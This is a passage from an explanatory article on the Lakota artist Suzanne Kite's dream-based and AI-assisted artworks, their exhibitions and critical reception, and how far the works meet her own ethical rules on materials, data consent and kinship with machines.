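However, Tang also calls the patterns of stones "AI translations of Kite's dreams". The MIT brochure says that Kite translated the dreams herself with Red Wing's kit, and the museum's announcement on e-flux also credits her with the translations. The museum is probably right, because its brochure traces the symbols from the dreams through the embroidery to the stones, with no software choosing them, while Tang mentions the AI only in passing. But Tang walked through the room with Kite, so her version deserves some weight. She may have been thinking of *Cosmologyscape*, from the same year, in which software does turn dreams into symbols.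 She also says that AI translated the dreams in some of Kite's embroideries but doesn't name them, and this could be true of some and not others.

### Wičhíŋčala Šakówiŋ

Wičhíŋčala Šakówiŋ, the Seven Little Girls, is the Lakota name for the Pleiades star cluster. The cluster corresponds to Black Elk Peak, in the Black Hills of South Dakota. This pairing is part of a larger system in which the movement of the stars guides the movement of people and their ceremonies across the land. The kapemni, the vortex in Kite's 2021 diagrams, represents this relationship. Kite writes that the match between the circle of stars and the circle of land is "more than a metaphor", and describes it as a spiritual landscape on which Lakota people act.

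She has given the name to two works, which are easy to confuse.

*Wičhíŋčala Šakówiŋ* is an installation dated 2023. The Museum of Contemporary Native Arts in Santa Fe showed it in 2025 under the English title *Seven Little Sisters*, in an exhibition called *Dreaming with AI*. Southwest Contemporary lists light, experimental sound, minerals, hide and motion as the elements of this work and *Dreamlike Star* together. According to the Albuquerque Journal, both works set rocks and minerals in sacred geometric patterns beside sound and light projections. The exhibition as a whole combined AI with Indigenous knowledge, but neither publication specifies a use of machine learning in *Seven Little Sisters*, so it is unclear whether this piece used any.

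The second is Kite's first score for full orchestra, which the American Composers Orchestra (ACO) commissioned. The ACO's published plan was for a piece of about ten minutes that Kite would develop over a two-year residency. The instrumentation was for about forty players: 20 strings, pairs of woodwinds, two horns, two trumpets, a trombone, a tuba, timpani, two more percussionists, a harp and a keyboard.

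MIT describes the score as a graphic part and written instructions that guide the conductor and players through a "mutual dream". Kite compares its sections to bodies in space, whose gravity pulls the musicians together before sending them into orbit. One instruction reads, "No sound should be made without a listening ear to another being", and the beings it lists include other instrumentalists and the stars.

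At seven points, one for each star, the players must vamp, or repeat a passage, until they achieve a dreamlike state. Nobody can know in advance how many repeats this will take, so a ten-minute running time is hard to guarantee. Presumably the conductor decides when the forty players have reached that state.

The ACO lists the premiere as 20 September 2024, by the Tucson Symphony Orchestra, and MIT also says the work debuted in Tucson that month. But the orchestra's *Earshot CoLABoratory* (2024) announced a free workshop session in which the orchestra would read drafts by Kite and three other Native composers, Raven Chacon, Laura Ortman and Michael Begay. The orchestra's *September in Review* (2024) also calls the event "readings". The first public performance was therefore apparently of a draft.

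AI was central to Kite's plan. Members of the public would describe their dreams before the concert, or the musicians would describe theirs in rehearsal. An app by Kite and her research team would then transcribe the dreams into Lakota symbols. The musicians would play partly from ordinary written music and partly from symbols projected on stage.

The score probably did not work this way in 2024. MIT's description does not mention an app or other people's dreams. It seems to treat the orchestral piece as another version of the *Dreamlike Star* score, which Kite based on three months of her own dreams. If so, she chose the symbols by hand for this work too, and the app was not used until a later one.

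### Cosmologyscape

That later use of software grew out of *Cosmologyscape*, which Kite makes with Alisha B. Wormsley, an artist from Pittsburgh. Kite borrowed the word "cosmologyscape" from the Tuscarora scholar and artist Jolene Rickard, and uses it to mean the relationships among humans and nonhumans in a place, including its land and sky.

The project began in 2020 with dreaming workshops for Black and Indigenous people. Creative Time, a New York organisation that commissions public art, paid for a website and a set of benches. Part of the project's argument, according to Creative Time's *Cosmologyscape* (2024), is that race and class affect who gets the time and space to rest, and that cities use loitering laws and spikes on ledges to keep people from sleeping in public.

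The website opened on 12 June 2024. People could submit dreams online or by text message and follow "Dream Paths", exercises by other artists. Software turns each dream into a digital quilt square using a set of 26 symbols, some Lakota and some from Black American traditions. Kite says in American Composers Orchestra's *Hello, America* (2026) that the Lakota symbols move dreams "from the other world into this one", while the African American symbols carry information for liberation and remembering ancestry. Wormsley told Elimelech that she picked symbols connected to her family, which she traces back to Africa before the Atlantic slave trade.

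According to the Albuquerque Journal, the program works from the dream's emotional content and narrative structure. It also recommends a herbal tea, and suggested chamomile when the newspaper's reviewer submitted an anxious dream.

To design the sculptural benches, the artists combined the dreams into one data set and ran it through what Creative Time calls "another machine learning process". The output set the benches' patterns, colours and contours, and fabricators built them from concrete, wood, foam and glass tiles. They stood among plants at 300 Ashland Place in Brooklyn from 20 September 2024, the day of the Tucson reading, to 3 November. At the opening reception on 22 September, six musicians played *Owíŋža Íčhiyopatȟapi*, a score in which Kite interprets the quilt.

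*Cosmologyscape* uses software where *Wógligleya* used the dreamers' own judgement, though it is less clear how much of that software relies on machine learning. The word "another" implies that the first step also does, but Creative Time calls the squares only "algorithmically generated", and neither artist has named a model or a training set in these accounts. A programmer could write a simple version without machine learning, using rules such as "if the dream mentions water, use this symbol".

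The change also affects whether people know what the symbols in a translation mean. A percussionist who picks lightning for a dream knows what it stands for, but someone who receives a square from the website has to work out why the software picked those symbols, or use them as a prompt to think about the dream again. Kite seems to want people to use them as a prompt. She told Elimelech that the symbols are a shared language for examining collective dreams, and that the project does not try to teach Lakota culture.

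Dreams can be very private, so the terms for sharing them matter. In the launch announcement, Wormsley promised a "secure, data protected dream journal". According to the most specific public summary, Artdaily's *Wagner Foundation presents an exhibition rooted in the power of collective dreaming* (2026), the artists require free, prior and informed consent, meaning that people agree without pressure, in advance and knowing what they are agreeing to. The artists then manage the data securely and intentionally destroy it. Participants get their tea recipes in return.

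The website also has a data governance plan. CUNY teaching materials direct students to the plan's sections on how the artists plan to use the data at collection and how others can access, share and reuse it. In their summaries, Artdaily and Elimelech don't give a date for the destruction or say whether it covers the quilt squares and the combined data set as well as the written dreams. A bench would remain after the text was deleted, although nobody could plausibly recover a dream from it.

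### Works of 2025 and 2026

Kite continued to make scores without dream-reading software. From 13 March to 3 May 2025, Bockley Gallery in Minneapolis held her first solo show at a commercial gallery in the United States, *Wičháȟpi Owihaŋke Waníča Kiŋ (Infinite Collapsing Star)*. The show was about black holes, and the gallery describes black deer hides with metallic embroidery, crystals and beads, and an installation of river rocks with clusters of glass beads. The designs translate fragments of dreams and also serve as scores. The rock installation's title is the word "opening" written nine times, and its materials are listed as "rocks, dreams, visual score".

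On 11 March 2026, the ACO premiered *Cosmologyscape: 7th Ave and 57th Street* in Carnegie Hall's Zankel Hall, whose street corner gives the piece its title. This was when the plan for an orchestra to play other people's dreams came closest to being realised. Carnegie Hall's *Hello, America* (2026) credits the piece to Kite alone, but the ACO also credits Wormsley, and Wormsley's programme note adds the web designers Schoooool.

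Before the performance, Sequenza21's *American Composers Orchestra Performs a New Work Crowd-Sourced by Dreams* (2026) explained that audience members submitted dreams online, and that an AI app would turn them into symbols projected on stage. The soloists Marilu Donovan (harp), Nava Dunkelman (percussion), JJJJJerome Ellis (saxophone) and Kite (violin) would improvise on the symbols as they appeared, alongside the orchestra. The article compared the piece to a concerto grosso, a Baroque form that sets a small group of soloists against a larger ensemble.

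The ACO's account confirms that the performance took place and that it turned dreams and symbols into sound, but doesn't describe how the software behaved. If the performance followed the plan, the software selected the symbols and the soloists decided how they sounded. An audience member could therefore have contributed a dream and not recognised it in the music.

Two weeks earlier, *Welcome to Cosmologyscape* had opened at the Wagner Foundation's gallery in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and was due to run until 26 June. People in the Boston area submitted dreams for an animation in the show, which also had textiles, sound works, a "dream office" for resting, and furniture that Kite and Wormsley made with Indigenous students from the University of Manitoba. The foundation announced a free "Day of Dreaming" for 20 June at the Royall House and Slave Quarters in Medford, with workshops and rest.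 The same year, Tate Papers published a lecture-performance by Kite on the project. She and Wormsley are working on a book about their methods.

Creative Capital still lists Kite's *Dreaming Roots / Blooms* as in progress. She plans to sleep on a hill in South Dakota, near her future burial plot and down the road from her grandfather's birthplace. A wearable computer would record her brain's electrical activity through sensors on her scalp (EEG) and use it to generate new designs, which she would then build from stones and prairie flowers.

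Kite plans to interview Lakota designers, linguists and elders about designs they love, then train a simple system to associate Lakota-style designs with Lakota words. The training described so far would connect designs to language, but she would still need examples or rules to connect brain signals to designs. Creative Capital presents the work as an experiment in whether a person can dream alongside a computer, and whether the computer can respond.

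## How exhibitions and critics have received the works, and whether they meet Kite's own rules

### The exhibition record

Museums and biennials have shown Kite's work regularly since 2018. This selection draws on her 2025 CV from Nome Gallery, the venues' records, and Contemporary Art Library's *Kite*, an archive entry that gives exhibition dates.

| Year | Venue | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SAW Video, Ottawa | *Listener* |
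| 2019 | Bemis Center, Omaha | *Íŋyaŋ Iyé* |
| 2021 | PS122 Gallery, New York, for the Vera List Center | *There lies the road* |
| 2022 | Hammer Museum, Los Angeles (*Lifes*) | Not named |
| 2023 | Shanghai Biennale | Not named |
| 2024 | Whitney Biennial, New York, 20 March to 11 August | A film, not named |
| 2024 | Haus der Kulturen der Welt, Berlin | *Dreamlike Star*, in performance |
| 2025 | MIT List Center, 30 January to 18 May | *Dreamlike Star*, *Wógligleya*, *Take Care My Boy*, *Her hair was heavy* |
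| 2025 | Museum of Contemporary Native Arts, Santa Fe, 21 March to 13 July | *Dreamlike Star*, *Seven Little Sisters*, *Cosmologyscape*, *Infinity* |
| 2026 | Wagner Foundation and Carnegie Hall | *Cosmologyscape* |
| 2026 | SITE Santa Fe, until 7 September | Two works from 2019 |

Nome's CV lists the Whitney biennial among Kite's group exhibitions with no further detail, but Bockley Gallery, which represents her in Minneapolis, places her in *The Land Wants You*, a film program. The Whitney Museum (2024) credits the film program as a whole to the biennial's two curators and four guest curators.

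*Íŋyaŋ Iyé* also appeared on the cover of the magazine Canadian Art, according to *Kite*, a profile by the Toronto media arts centre InterAccess. The profile doesn't identify the issue, but it may be spring 2021, which included Riel Bellow's interview with Kite and a photograph of the sculpture. The profile also seems to place "Making Kin with the Machines" in Canadian Art, although the essay came out in the Journal of Design and Science.

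The SITE Santa Fe show was a new staging of *Indian Theater*, a survey of Native performance and art that Bard's Hessel Museum first held in 2023. Gochman Family Collection's *Indian Theater* lists Kite's *Potential Transformation of Power* and *Otakiya Thehpi Chapcheyazala (Black Currant Hide Manyfold)* there. Bockley also offered a 2024 deer hide at Powerhouse Arts in Brooklyn, apparently in 2026. The caption in Powerhouse Arts' *Bockley Gallery* lists its materials as hide, conductive thread, glass beads and dreams.

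Some accounts of Kite's career claim too much. Arts Help, an online arts publication, calls her the first Indigenous artist to use machine learning and the first to present ontological arguments about AI. *Kite*, a profile by United States Artists, which gave her a fellowship in 2023, calls her "one of the first American Indian artists" to use machine learning. That wording is safer, and it doesn't cover Indigenous artists elsewhere in the world. Arts Help's second claim looks wrong, because Archer Pechawis made an ontological argument in the Cree section of the 2018 essay he co-wrote with Kite.

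### What critics have argued

Few independent critics have written about Kite at length. The reviews of *Listener* in C Mag and of *Íŋyaŋ Iyé* in Flash Art are useful mainly as descriptions. Rachel M. Tang's 2025 article in ArtReview makes the fullest argument.

Tang starts from the public image of AI as an opaque, godlike force, or as the source of the smooth "slop" that fills the internet. She argues that Kite's attention to materials counters this image by showing the technology as inputs and outputs that humans and nonhumans shape together. She also sees the braid as continuing a history of technologies that Indigenous women have made and worn, such as the jingle dress, which Ojibwe communities conceived as a healing technology during the 1918 influenza pandemic.

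Kite also wants to make work that is "legible to [her] elders", and Tang thinks this puts Indigenous viewers ahead of the museums that show it. However, Tang doesn't quote any elders on whether a finished work is legible to them. The best evidence is indirect. Santee Witt and members of his family performed in *Wógligleya*, and Kite's cousin Corey Stover made a video with her.

The Albuquerque Journal's reviewer approached the Santa Fe show as a curious outsider and found "the key" to the rest of it in *Cosmologyscape*, because its premise is simple and visitors immediately see their dreams become patterns. The reviewer called it probably the most accessible work there and said that even children enjoy it, with the one reservation that people probably need some curiosity about dreams to enjoy the exhibition.

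The Vera List Center commissioned Bellow's *Song of Curves* for the 2021 exhibition, and Bellow had already interviewed Kite that spring. Bellow calls the show "an open ceremony" and a proposition for a Good Way of relating. The closest any of these texts comes to criticism is Bellow's remark that there is "something non-consensual, but ultimately kind" in how the installation touches its visitors. Sensors that respond to people as they walk through a room do raise a question about consent, and Kite's own protocols emphasize asking first, but Bellow doesn't pursue the question.

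Host institutions published the MIT brochure and the Vera List catalogue, and Southwest Contemporary's notice of the Santa Fe show reads like a host's text too. All three are good sources for dates, materials and Kite's intentions, but a host institution is unlikely to publish a negative judgment of its own exhibition.

None of these reviews is negative, though there may be hostile ones elsewhere. The critics mostly explain Kite's ideas and assume the works follow her ethics. Arts Help goes furthest, praising her for "employing sustainable natural materials". This praise is strange because the installation uses sensors, projectors and synthetic hair, and Kite had called computational art an inherent failure because of its supply chain.

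Another Indigenous AI project has faced harder questions. In *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol on AI Art?*, Di Liscia (2026) asked the Yawanawa people of Brazil and the artist Refik Anadol how they reconciled their collaboration with the data centers, mining and water use that threaten Indigenous lands. Chief Nixiwaka replied that the Yawanawa could not answer for the technology industry, and asked those who work with the technology to look at where its minerals and water come from. Mariana Maia, who helped structure the project, acknowledged the contradiction. She said the project's benefits did not cancel out AI's impacts, but that Indigenous peoples should not have to stay outside new technology to be consistent.

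Reviewers could ask Kite the same question but haven't, perhaps because she has been asking a version of it herself since 2018.

### Hungry listening

Both Tang and the MIT List Visual Arts Center discuss Kite's audiences in terms of "hungry listening", a term from the Stó:lō scholar and artist Dylan Robinson's 2020 book of that name. Tang explains it as a settler-colonial habit of wanting to consume Indigenous song while refusing to recognise it as knowledge, document and law. In the MIT brochure's account, a hungry listener wants familiar things and certain information, and cares less about timbre, touch and texture. Robinson compares this to starving, in which the drive to satisfy hunger makes a person lose their sense of relationship to anything else.

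If a museum visitor sees the stones of *Dreamlike Star* and immediately wants to know what each symbol means, they are, in Robinson's terms, treating the score as information to collect. Kite's scores give this visitor only part of that information. A Lakota viewer may recognise symbols that others see as patterns, and the dreamer may know things that neither does. Tang quotes the principle behind this: "our [Indigenous] knowledge is not for all people, nor for at all times". Witt was following it when he told Kite that he had to keep secrets.

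The MIT exhibition partly satisfied viewers' desire for explanation. Its brochure reproduces Sadie Red Wing's chart of Lakota visual grammar and explains how several of the scores work. But Kite chose a published system, so the chart reveals only what Red Wing had already made public.

Avoiding hungry listening is a good reason not to press Witt about his song, but a poor reason to leave out where a processor came from, since no ceremonial restriction covers a supplier's name. Under Kite's own rules, builders should also be transparent with the people their work affects.

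### The works against the eleven questions

Kite has not published her answers to the eleven questions for any work, so anyone checking the works against them has to rely on catalogues, captions and interviews.

Of Kite's rules, the works best meet the one on consultation. Vera List Center's *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)* (2021), the exhibition catalogue, names the people Kite learned from and includes some of what they told her. John Duane Goes In Center connected the agates of the Black Hills to the story of Inyan (Rock), who was lonely and bled dry to create the world. Scott Benesiinaabandan told her that he considers dreaming "the most important technology we have". These conversations concern stones, dreams and making. In her chapter, Kite also asks builders to consult people who know about mining, but the catalogue credits nobody in that role.

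There is also some evidence of compensation. Tang reports that Kite's work lets her move research funds to Lakota elders and knowledge holders, and the MIT brochure says she hired the designer who combined the dreams in *Wógligleya*. Neither source gives amounts. Kite's question about compensation also covers how payment affects the people who receive it, which would take much longer to find out.

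It is harder to show that the raw materials meet Kite's rules. Nome Gallery quotes Sophie Landres, who writes that the deer hides in one series came from the Laurentian mountains, in Quebec, and that their conductive thread is not electrified. But a visitor cannot learn which country the copper in *Íŋyaŋ Iyé* came from. An artist who buys a few circuit boards has almost no power to trace the metals in them. Still, the communities and lands around the mines are stakeholders under Kite's rules, and none of the captions or catalogues identifies them or records anything given back to them.

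Synthetic hair is a problem too. It is usually plastic, and the 2021 installation used three hundred feet of it.

There is little record of how the works were constructed or how their internal parts were prepared. The caption for *Íŋyaŋ Iyé* lists handmade circuitry, and Kite confirmed to Bellow that she had once built a computer. Building a computer normally means assembling factory-made parts, so the builder controls only the last stage. Kite may have made offerings as she worked, and she has no obligation to publicise that.

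Running the program raises the problem of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on text from about eight million web pages without asking the people who wrote them. In a note to her text "Androids Made of Mourning Metals", which United States Artists reprints, Kite explains that she prompted most of the language with the first line, modified it slightly, and used a GPT-2 trained on "a curated library of texts". This almost certainly means extra training on top of OpenAI's, because a library that one artist can choose is far too small to teach a model English. Kite could consult the authors in her own library, or at least choose them with care, but she couldn't do either for the text OpenAI used. *Cosmologyscape* has much stricter rules for the dreams it collects, with consent in advance and deletion afterwards, perhaps partly because Kite had more control over that material.

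Kite has thought most about transformation. In *Something is Coming* (2018), she and Nathan Young turned water into electrical power and then into audible noise. She told Bellow that the ability to transform is what is sacred. She then asked, without claiming to have an answer, whether the source of power is the song or "the river that has been dammed to power the speakers", and whether the two can be reconciled.

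Visitors were welcomed fairly well in 2021, with a catalogue, wall diagrams of the method and a performance. Kite's method also requires a feast for the tools, but the catalogue doesn't record one.

The last two questions concern a work's continuing use and its end. In "Androids Made of Mourning Metals", Kite repeats her rule that makers are responsible for an object's afterlife. She applies it most clearly in the planned destruction of dream data, but has published no similar plan for the braids. Sales also complicate this responsibility. Gochman Family Collection's *Deer Woman's new Certificate-of-Indian-Blood-skin* lists *Potential Transformation of Power* among the collection's works, so someone else now looks after it.

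Kite's main reply to these criticisms is to agree about the hardware. All of these works fall short of her rule that the physical components have to be ethical first, and no artist could fix that alone. She still thinks digital art "can be self-critical and ethical", as she told BlackFlash, a Canadian art magazine. She said people need to keep asking who a technology is for, what its materials are and how to build reciprocity into it.

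The speaker in "Androids Made of Mourning Metals" tells anyone who wants to approach the metals in a Good Way to "apologize now", because each metal holds a ghost that somebody wrenched from the earth. A footnote credits Corey Stover, who told Kite this over the phone. An apology is probably the most an artist can offer for a circuit board she has already bought, but it doesn't undo the damage from mining.

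### Kin and instrument

"Making Kin with the Machines" treats AI systems as possible relatives. The Albuquerque Journal misquotes its call to find them a place in our circle of "relationships", printing "friendships" instead. This makes the idea sound milder, because kinship in the essay involves duties. Yet in Tang's account, Kite sees AI as an instrument or vessel, not a collaborator.

The dates give only weak support to the idea that Kite changed her mind between 2018 and 2025. When the MIT show opened in January 2025, she wrote in Surface about ethical relationships with "AI and other non-human intelligences". ArtReview published Tang's account two months later. Tang was paraphrasing, so Kite's exact words might have been less categorical.

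The two views fit together better if the kin are the stones and metals, and the software is something people do with them. Witt's ceremonial drum, an instrument with stones around its rim, is clearly more than a tool to him. A braid full of copper and silicon could have a similar standing, since people can owe care to an instrument without counting it as a co-author.

This doesn't fully resolve the tension. The Vera List catalogue describes an attempt to build a relationship between visitors and "the computer as a nonhuman entity", which means the computer itself and not just its minerals. A relationship also normally leaves room for the other side to object. Kite saw this difficulty as early as 2019, when she told Adjacent that it feels magical when a machine learning model does something unexpected, but that this is only a first step and is "almost forcing objects to be listened to on your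 terms".

Her remark describes the braid accurately. The software can produce results that surprise an artist between her training examples, but it cannot switch to a different kind of sound, or to silence, to suit any preference the copper might have. If the metals have something to communicate, the training gives them no obvious way to do it.

Kite calls her alternative listening without ears. Her grandfather Maȟpíya Nážiŋ told her that "the ears are a mind thing" and that a person hears spirits through their own spirit. On this view, the sensors cannot hear the stones for her, but they might put her in a state where she can listen, as the shuffled recording of her voice did in *Listener*.

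Kite discusses the problem with two researchers, Biddle and Marchetti, in *On Stones, Ethical Failures, and Epistemological Wormholes*, a published conversation that starts from the kinship essay and the different versions of *Íŋyaŋ Iyé*. According to the abstract, they discuss what this kind of listening can teach people about technology, how it challenges the idea of a universal or neutral ethics for machine learning, and how it bears on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves. The abstract does not specify the "ethical failures" of the title, but they may include the mined hardware and the one-sided listening, both of which Kite had already criticised.

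Kite's unfinished *Dreaming Roots / Blooms* comes closer to treating the computer as kin. Creative Capital says she would "converse through dreams" with the computer and make a documentary in conversation with the AI. But the computer would have had no part in choosing the vocabulary it answers in.
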